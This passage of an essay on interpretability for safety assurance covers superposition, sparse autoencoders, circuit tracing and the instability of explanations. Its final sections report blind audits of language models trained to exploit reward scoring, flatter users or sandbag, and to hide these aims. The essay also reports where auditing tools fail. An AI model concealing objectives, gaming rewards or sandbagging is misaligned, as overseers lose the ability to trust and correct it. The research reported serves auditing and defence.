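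Even a well-supported claim of this kind is less useful to an engineer than the comment above the braking rule. When REQ_12 failed, an engineer could correct one number and argue that the rest of the program was unchanged. But adjusting node 412 changes the input to every later node that receives its signal, including any counterweights, so the engineer would have to rerun the tests of the rest of the network.

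## Features and circuits as alternatives to single nodes

Many nodes are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Describing node 412 as a pedestrian detector may therefore leave out other things it responds to. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a node in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to load a web page) and Korean text. In one image classifier, a node responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

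Polysemantic nodes also make the weights between them hard to interpret. *What are polysemantic neurons?* points out that if two connected nodes encode five features each, the single weight between them affects 25 links between features. An engineer who changes the weight to repair one link also changes the other 24. Anthropic therefore proposes describing a network by its features, which are the properties of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a pedestrian" or "this text is Korean".

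### Three features in two nodes

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. In this picture, a feature is a direction, and the arrow extends further in that direction when the feature is stronger. A layer with two nodes has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has nodes by using directions that are not all at right angles.

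Suppose that two nodes have to represent three features, and that their activations can be negative. The best spacing is 120 degrees, with every arrow of length 1:

```
              node 1    node 2
pedestrian     1         0
bus           -1/2       0.866
fog           -1/2      -0.866
```

A later node can read a feature by using that feature's row as its weights. If there is only a pedestrian, the pedestrian reading is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, and the bus reading is 1·(−1/2) + 0·0.866 = −1/2, which is the interference between the two features. A ReLU in the later node sets negative values to zero, so the readings are correct as long as the features appear one at a time.

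| Present in the image | Node 1 | Node 2 | Pedestrian reading | Bus reading | Fog reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and bus | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two features present, both readings drop to half. With all three, the arrows cancel, and the layer is in the same state as for an empty road on a clear day. Superposition works well when features rarely coincide, but safety engineers worry about coincidences such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus in fog. A real layer has thousands of nodes, so its directions can overlap far less than these do, and a single coincidence does less harm.

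Ablating a node gives a confusing result here. Setting node 2 to zero leaves the pedestrian reading correct, but the layer then outputs (−1/2, 0) for both a bus and a fog bank, so no later node can distinguish them. Node 2 carries the difference between a bus and a fog bank and is not a detector for either one.

A node can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer has only two features, pedestrian at (0.707, 0.707) and bus at (0.707, −0.707), both nodes respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says researchers often confuse polysemanticity with superposition. The distinction matters to an engineer because a change of axes recovers both features perfectly in the two-feature layer, while the three-feature layer loses some information whenever features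 coincide. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clean examples of both single-meaning nodes and superposition in trained language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns them from the activations of the first. Researchers run the original network on a large collection of inputs and save one layer's activations, x, for each. The autoencoder then does two calculations, and its training program tries to make a third number small:

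```
f    = ReLU(W_enc (x - b_pre) + b_enc)       strengths of the features
x'   = W_dec f + b_pre                       rebuilt activations
loss = |x - x'|² + λ (f1 + f2 + f3 + ...)    what training reduces
```

The encoder, W_enc, turns the activations into a longer list of feature strengths. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction for each feature, multiplies it by the feature's strength and adds up the results. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the constants (b_pre and b_enc) using many saved activations, but does not change the original network. The directions must keep a length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and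 lengthening the directions.

The three-feature layer shows why the penalty is necessary. Its directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the same activations with zero error. But the second set describes a picture of a lone pedestrian as also containing a bus and fog. The penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. Suppose a pedestrian is the only feature present and has a true strength of 1. If the autoencoder reports a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, the reported strength is 0.9, a tenth too low, even though all the autoencoder's directions are right. Newer designs reduce this error. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but a worse reconstruction, and there is no formula for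 choosing a value that suits a safety argument.

Training doesn't name the features, so researchers look at the inputs for which each one is strongest and write a description, or have a language model write it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two known faults in such features, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a pedestrian feature might be divided into narrower ones, such as one for people on crossings and another for people in dark coats. In absorption, a general feature stays off in cases that a narrower one covers. The feature labelled "pedestrian" could then be at zero for a child on a scooter because a scooter feature is active instead, and an engineer who monitored only the pedestrian feature would miss the child.

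### From features to a circuit

An attribution graph shows how a network gets from one active feature to the next on a single input, which a list of features does not. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a block of nodes computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They used the graphs to trace how a language model went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

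In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the program first runs the model on the question and records every activation. It then freezes the steps that do not treat signals in proportion, such as the attention weights (which determine how much the model takes from each earlier word) and the normalisation. With these fixed at their values for this question, it can calculate how much of a later component t comes from an earlier component s:

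```
contribution of s to t = activation of s × rate at which t changes with s
flow from s to t       = (contribution of s to t / activation of t)
                         × contribution of t to the output
```

If s supplies 3 of t's activation of 4, and t adds 2 to the answer's score, then three quarters of that 2, or 1.5, flows from s through t. The researcher discards the small flows, which leaves a graph that leads from the words of the question to the answer.

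Contributions are overcounted where a block multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each signal by the rate at which the output changes with it gives 6 for both, a total of 12. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the rates at every such multiplication, and prove that the contributions then add up to the output.

Because the attention weights are fixed before the tracing begins, the graph can show what the model did with the word "Dallas" but not why it attended to that word. A graph made for one question also doesn't describe how the model answers another, and two analysts might draw different graphs for the same question.

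### The part that no feature explains

The rebuilt activations never match the real ones exactly, so researchers usually add the difference, x − x', back in to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. This difference appears in the circuit as an error term, a component with no description. In their tests of autoencoder features, Arora and colleagues included error terms in a circuit whenever they scored high enough. Such a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour very well while relying partly on numbers that nobody has interpreted.

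Even a small remainder can change a decision. If an alarm goes off at a signal of 1 and the autoencoder rebuilds only 0.98, the missing 2% keeps the alarm from going off. A much larger remainder would change nothing if it lay in a direction that later layers ignore. The reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions depend on the remainder. An engineer can measure this more directly by running the network without the remainder and counting the decisions that change, though the count holds only for the inputs tested.

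Training may also miss rare features, because the loss is an average over the saved activations. A feature that appears in one image out of 100,000 adds so little to the average that it may never be given a direction, and whatever the network does with it ends up in the remainder. In a safety case for a car, failing to find a feature for clothing colour would therefore be weak evidence that the network does not rely on the colour of pedestrians' clothes, since the feature may be too rare for training to find.

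### The case for going back to nodes

These faults are one reason Arora and colleagues returned to nodes. They argue that earlier comparisons had put nodes at a disadvantage. In a transformer, a block of nodes sends its activations through another set of weights, which mix them into the block's output. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the numbers in this mixed output, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. Unlike the numbers in the mixed output, each of these activations passes through its own activation function, and they suggest that this makes training more likely to line features up with nodes.

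Their main test used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". Some of the sentences had a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranking ones on 40 new pairs. The margin here is between the right verb form and the wrong one. They set everything outside the selected circuit to its average and calculated

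```
faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit active - margin with nothing active)
               / (margin of the intact model - margin with nothing active)
```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. In the reverse test, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, the ideal result is 0.

Circuits made of node activations were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits made of mixed outputs. Autoencoder features had a small advantage over nodes, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes with the frozen-model method instead of an older one that averages gradients over ten steps. About 200 nodes, counting a node separately at each word, then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Results were similar in two Gemma models, where nodes were competitive with autoencoder features.

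This is good evidence that autoencoders are unnecessary for finding a small circuit for verb agreement, but weaker evidence that 200 nodes can produce the behavior on their own. The other nodes were held at their averages, so the circuit could still rely on their steady signals, as in the example of node C. Arora and colleagues also tried setting the other nodes to zero, and nodes still gave the smallest circuits. Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, so a circuit could overshoot on some sentences, undershoot on others and still score 1.

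They then traced the question about Dallas in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The program found 257 nodes, and they picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoders in a different model, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one node in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

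*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, reports a similar but less rigorous experiment, in which patching one node raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. Several earlier ways of choosing the node had failed, so the result is stronger evidence that influential nodes exist than that they are easy to find.

The circuits are less tidy than their group names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" nodes responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" nodes responds mainly to words ending in "un". In the verb experiment, an important node has negative activations for plural subjects in English and positive ones for Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". These nodes are still polysemantic. Arora and colleagues showed that a few nodes can control a behaviour, but each of those nodes can still have several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues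 (2026) still describe widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting nodes one at a time, and the verb experiment doesn't contradict this.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 nodes by hand from all their circuits for such questions, because the nodes were active for every dataset and seemed to carry no information specific to the task. Removing them is reasonable for explaining an answer about Texas, but the nodes, like node C, could still matter in an analysis of hardware faults.

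They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them. The links are even more numerous, and they needed about 100,000 of them among the 1,000 highest-scoring nodes to reach 80% faithfulness with links as well as nodes. No reviewer could go through that many to check how a model chooses between "is" and "are", let alone how a car recognises a pedestrian.

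### Removing a direction instead of a unit

An experiment in favour of directions comes from Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Oskin trained a small language model with 125 million weights, in which a quarter of each block's budget went to special units. Each unit computes two values, A and B, between 0 and 1, and outputs two combinations of them:

```
A and B        =  A · B
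A and not B    =  A · (1 - B)
```

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. The operation is readable by design, although A and B can each be mixtures of many features. Fewer than ten units in the whole model made clear use of both values. One, in the first layer, separates common function words and punctuation ("the", commas) from content words such as "Nintendo".

Ablating this unit raised the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next word, so a rise of 0.001 lowers that probability by a tenth of a percent. Oskin then removed the direction that distinguishes function words from content words, which deletes the signal from every unit that carries it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that responds to sentence boundaries,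 the ratio was 228.

Both ratios compare removing a feature's direction with removing a random direction, not with removing the single unit. Since removing a random direction may do almost no harm, the ratios don't show how much the model lost in absolute terms. Removing a direction also affects the features that overlap with it. In the three-feature layer, removing the bus direction lowers the pedestrian reading from 1 to 0.75. Some of the damage in Oskin's experiment may have come from overlapping features, because the damage from removing the function-word direction was only 1.6 times as concentrated on function words as it would otherwise have been. The factor for sentence boundaries was a more convincing 4.2.

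Even so, the result resembles the alarm that either of two nodes can trigger, where ablating one node has no effect. Oskin attributes this to training, which spreads the feature over many units so that none of them is necessary. Ablating all the special units together supports this explanation, since it raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the effects of ablating them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5 nats. However, ablating the same number of randomly chosen ordinary nodes raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the increase is not specific to the special units.

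Oskin's finding that single units barely matter is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that a single node can switch an answer. Oskin measured ordinary next-word prediction, while Arora and colleagues measured answers to one type of question and chose the node for its influence on those answers. A node that determines the answers to questions about state capitals could have almost no effect on average prediction, because such questions are rare in text. An average over all inputs is therefore a poor assurance test for a component that matters only in an emergency.

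Goodfire, which removed nodes in its demonstration with *The Lion King*, has also worked with a different unit, pieces of the network's weights. Its parameter decomposition method splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. The pieces should be as simple as possible, and the ones a given input does not need must be removable in any combination without much change to the output. In toy models with known mechanisms, this method can recover mechanisms that do not line up with nodes, attention heads or layers. Goodfire notes that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in larger networks. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire describe moving from sparse autoencoders to the geometric structure of activations, so even specialists in features have not settled on which unit to analyze.

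### Making the network easier to read from the start

Developers can design a network so that its parts are easier to interpret, rather than searching for the right unit after training. One way is to force most weights to zero, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did in 2025 in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Between two fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes, each node in the second layer receives 1,000 signals, but if only 1% of the weights are nonzero, it receives ten on average. An engineer who adjusted node 412 would then need to recheck about ten nodes in the next layer first, instead of a thousand, although the change could still spread through later layers.

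Such constraints tend to reduce capability. If the two nodes in the driving example could not use overlapping directions, the designer would have to stop detecting the bus, the pedestrian or the fog, or add a third node. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary, an earlier Anthropic design penalized superposition, which hurt performance, so the researchers partly allowed it back in. The model then roughly matched an ordinary one, and its nodes were still easier to interpret. However, the test of interpretability was lenient. Evaluators, who included some of the paper's authors, read about 20 snippets of text per node and judged whether the node made sense at first glance.

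With a quarter of its budget in readable units, Oskin's model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model of the same size, but after two passes through the training data it scored 79.0% on a grammar test, against 82.3% for the ordinary model. A later version with units that carry information over from earlier words closed about half of this gap. With half the budget in readable units, prediction was noticeably worse. At three quarters and above, training ran normally for thousands of steps, then collapsed before finishing, and the model made entirely of readable units failed soonest. Oskin trained each version only once, so the exact breaking point is uncertain.

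## Repeated analyses and blind tests of explanations

Suppose a carmaker shows an assessor a circuit of 200 nodes and says it detects pedestrians. The assessor has no correct description to compare this with, but can test it indirectly. The assessor can ask a second analyst to examine the same network and see whether the two descriptions agree, or plant a flaw in a copy of the network and see whether the analysts find it without being told about it. Neither test is conclusive, because two analysts can make the same mistake and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. But an explanation that fails either test is weak evidence for an assurance case.

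### Explaining one small network in 45,000 ways

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One of these had two hidden layers of three nodes and did the job of REQ_20, giving 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. They removed its nodes and links in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave only right answers. For each circuit, they looked for ways that fitted the activations to read the nodes as logic gates, such as "at least one input is on". They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

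The counting network shows how one node can have two readings. Its node h1 has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so an analyst who labels it "on" or "off" has to choose a threshold. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes h1 mean "at least one sensor reports an obstacle", and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both sensors report an obstacle". The higher threshold fails in the original network because h2 already has that second meaning, so the labels no longer distinguish one sensor reporting an obstacle from neither doing so. If the network also had a third node that was on only when both sensors were clear, the labels of that node and h2 would determine the output, and either reading of h1 would fit.

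Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for nodes that carry out its steps. They patched those nodes with activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to the nodes.

As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

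These counts are high partly because the networks' task was simple. Testing a network on only four combinations of inputs rules out few explanations, and networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer possible explanations. A driving network faces far more varied inputs, but nobody has shown that this would leave only one explanation.

Whether an explanation has to be unique is also debatable. Méloux and colleagues point out that somebody who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. In assurance, the difficulty arises with untested inputs. An assessor who mistook one of the two sensor networks for the other would correctly predict all four rows of the table, but not the output when both sensors read 0.5.

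### One analysis with 15,840 settings

Analysts choose among the explanations that fit by running a published method with settings they can defend. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two analysts working this way would reach the same conclusion. Mahale ran the test because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Finding a circuit for this involves seven choices:

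- the objective that ranks the links between components
- the value that replaces an ablated activation
- the kind of corrupted sentence
- the score that judges the circuit
- the cut-off for that score
- the sentence template
- the sample of sentences

Mahale took every option from published code and registered the plan before the main run. One objective crashed on the software library's own standard task. The remaining options gave 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561.

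A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate it and how many components it has. The table shows how many circuits produced each claim.

| Dominant layers | Few components | Moderate number | Many components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

The most common claim, that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers, accounts for 41.1% of the circuits. The second most common, that it depends on a few components in late layers, accounts for 28.5%. Two assessors who each received a different one of these claims would look for the behaviour at opposite ends of the model.

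Mahale measures disagreement with a flip rate, the chance that two settings drawn at random lead to different claims. Suppose that three analysts answer "early" and two answer "late". The five analysts form ten pairs. The three who answered "early" form three agreeing pairs and the other two form one, so six of the ten pairs disagree. If n_c analysts out of N make claim c, the general formula is

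```
flip rate = 1 - [sum over all claims c of n_c (n_c - 1)] / [N (N - 1)]

example:    1 - (3·2 + 2·1) / (5·4) = 0.6
```

The flip rate for the 7,561 circuits is 73.2%, and the maximum with nine possible claims is about 89%. Mahale proposes that providers file a claim only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it. Even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80% of settings to agree, nearly twice the share of the most common claim.

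Agreeing in advance on the most influential setting, the score that judges the circuit, would lower the flip rate only to 59.4%. Fixing the sample of sentences instead would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the circuit matters more. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 links led to the same claim. Circuits this large cannot fit into a few components, so by the counts in the table the claim must be "many components, early layers". About two thirds of the circuits that support the most common claim are therefore far too large for a person to read.

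Mahale then dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of links. These circuits still led to different claims about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits carry some information. Circuits with 5,000 links or more always led to the same claim, while those with only ten links, few enough for a person to check, led to different claims in 45% of pairs.

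The flip rate counts every combination of settings in Mahale's grid equally. Real analysts may cluster around a few popular settings and agree more often. The cut-off also left the grid unbalanced, with one of the four scores supplying 52% of the surviving circuits. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repeat on a second model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other networks. But an assessor can no longer assume that a second analyst using a published method would get the same result, and could reasonably ask a carmaker to repeat the analysis with other settings.

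### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two circuits can use different links and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. They gave language models a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five models of the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, varying how common the words were while keeping the method and its settings fixed.

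Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time. The circuits had seemed to specialise in rare or common words, since two circuits for different word frequencies in the largest model shared only 37% of their combined links. But two circuits for the same frequency shared only 38%. Links that appeared for one frequency alone also raised accuracy on the other frequencies, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own frequency. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the circuits in those models did differ in what they computed.

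If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the contradictory claims would be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale checked this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, but some of this agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
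```

If two circuits are each right on 90% of the sentences and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of them (0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1), and kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right.

The circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. They were right about 88% to 96% of the time, so the calculation above gives a chance agreement of 79% to 92%. Their agreement on single examples is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism. The links that help with every word frequency are much better evidence.

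Mahale's kappa is not decisive either, because some of the disagreement it measures may come from weak circuits. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the sentences, so many of the comparisons are between circuits that barely perform the task. This weakness may come partly from Mahale's ranking methods, which estimate each link's effect from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one such method, EAP-IG, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy. Circuits of the same size from their main method, which tests links by replacing their signals, recovered 79% to 99%.

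The two results can also both be true, because one team repeated the same procedure on different inputs, while Mahale changed the procedure. An assessor could require everyone to use the same procedure, which would make circuits easier to compare but wouldn't show that the procedure is a good one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Testers often keep every outgoing link of a selected component, including links that the method did not select. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the links common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. An assessor who reads that a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour should therefore ask which links were active during the test.

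### Circuits that recur and circuits that belong to one task

A circuit can be reproducible without being specific to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice knowledge questions, in five language models. The researchers extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and treated the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits as the circuit for the task.

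Circuits made up of attention heads and whole blocks of nodes were consistent across examples of the same task. In the median case, 89% of the components in a single example's circuit were also in the task's circuit. But ablating a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

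The pattern reversed for single nodes. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the nodes in one example's circuit were also in the task's circuit. In the one model where the researchers tried sparse autoencoder features, these behaved much like nodes.

If the carmaker's circuit consisted of large components, removing it might stop the car from braking for pedestrians, but it might also stop the car from reading road signs and following lane markings. A circuit of single nodes could be specific to pedestrians but change from one photograph to the next.

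The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The circuits that two ranking methods produced for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. When one of these methods was applied to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56.

### Keeping only the components that survive a vote

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat an unstable analysis many times and keep only the components that recur. To find the circuit for crocodiles, they take a set of crocodile photographs, delete each one with 60% probability, and run an existing circuit method on the rest. They do this 1,000 times with different deletions. The final circuit contains the components selected in more than 95% of the runs. It leaves out those selected in fewer than 5%, and also those in between, which count as undecided.

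This vote comes with a guarantee. If somebody swaps one photograph for another, the swap matters only in runs that keep the photograph, which are 40% of the total. A component with more than 95% of the votes can therefore lose at most 40 points, which leaves it with more than 55%, still a majority. If two photographs change, the change can affect up to 64% of the runs, and the component could lose its majority. For a voting threshold t and a deletion probability p, the number of changes that the vote can withstand is

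```
r = log(1.5 - t) / log(p), rounded down
```

With a threshold of t = 0.95 and 60% of the examples deleted in each run (p = 0.6), r is 1. Raising r to 59 at the same threshold would require deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only for large sets. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the shares come from a finite number of runs. It covers only which side the majority is on, so a repeat on the changed photographs might not pass the 95% threshold again.

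Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on their own, with everything else in the network set to zero. On a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits classified 95% correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many components. But they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100%. An assessor would also need to know how often the crocodile circuit labels a photograph "crocodile" when it doesn't show one.

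The guarantee covers changes to the set of examples but not the other choices in Mahale's grid, such as the ablation value or the score. A component can also be selected in every vote for the wrong reason. For digital watches, the vote left out nodes that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, since a wrist is not part of a watch. But if the network does use wrists to recognise watches, that is a flaw an assessor needs to know about, and the certified circuit would hide it without removing it from the network.

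### Checking explanations against a network that has learned nothing

Tests with a known answer are older than circuit analysis. Saliency maps, a popular way to explain image classifiers, colour each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that shows what the network has learned should change. Maps based on plain gradients did, but those from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed while the upper layers became random. Guided backpropagation maps look convincing because they mostly trace the edges in the picture, including those of objects.

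An assessor can reject a method that fails this check, but passing it does not show that a method is reliable. A map can depend on the weights and still mislead, and later theorems show that some common attribution methods can do no better than guessing on certain questions about a model. The check also does not test whether an explanation helps anyone find a fault, so researchers plant faults to find out.

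### Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used during training, and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

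The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, cleverly designed questions and searches of the training data. Because they had both the weights and the training data, their success does not show how much the tools for examining the model's internals contributed. A team can find a planted objective by searching the training data, without examining any activations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the model not to confess to it. The agent ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated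 each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many prescribed openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
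| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them and returned the results. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than conversation. None of the three techniques requires access to weights or activations.

Internal tools helped in some cases. For models trained on documents with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any kind of model.

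The low scores partly reflect the agent's ability. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful clues, but the agent used the tools too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same output. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often it would have wrongly flagged a harmless model.

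Internal tools do better in other tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In three tasks where a model keeps a secret, the trained model beat earlier internal tools every time and at least matched the best questioning method in two. In the AuditBench experiment, the same kind of tool beat plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours. The benefit of internal access therefore depends on the tool, the behaviour and how the behaviour was planted.

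Blind audits by people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a blind audit for sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance on a test, with ten models and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the auditors knew the answers. The researchers recommend such games for exposing weaknesses in a method, but not as a reliable basis for a safety case.

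### Counting false alarms

In the medical test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the auditor could miss a real flaw or report one that didn't exist. Liu and Yang used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models, including two neural networks, that predict death or dependency from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They made 24 copies of these models and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. The flaws were large. For a patient in an affected subgroup, a predicted risk of 50% in the clean model became 27% in the flawed copy.

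The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could give a model data on invented patients and read the predictions, but it could not see the weights, and nobody told it that some models had planted flaws. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they already knew which three kinds to look for.

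The auditor also reported many other problems, including about eleven per run that could be checked. Of the 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real jumps that were too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital using such an audit would have to test every report before changing anything.

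Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of the two clean neural networks. The formulas it then wrote to imitate the networks captured 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only send queries. Access to the weights therefore barely improved the formulas for these two networks. The comparison does not show whether weights help to find flaws, because both networks were clean. Even the accurate formulas were long, and the typical formula across all the models had 128 terms.

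An auditor of a medical model with 25 inputs can vary age or blood pressure and see how the prediction changes. A pedestrian detector takes in many thousands of pixels, and few combinations of pixel values look like a street, so an auditor who relies on queries needs a good supply of realistic scenes. The medical result is strong evidence that queries can expose large flaws in small models, but it provides little evidence about models that process camera images.

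It is also unclear whether success with planted flaws carries over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant hidden behaviours with narrow extra training, and that results can vary a great deal with how they do it. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool found the behaviour in 87% of runs when the models had learned it from documents and received the weaker training against confession. When the models had learned the same behaviours from conversations, the tool's advantage was much smaller, and it largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A carmaker that reports a high detection rate for planted flaws should therefore state how it planted them and try more than one way.

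## Training experiments in which one architecture yields different behaviour

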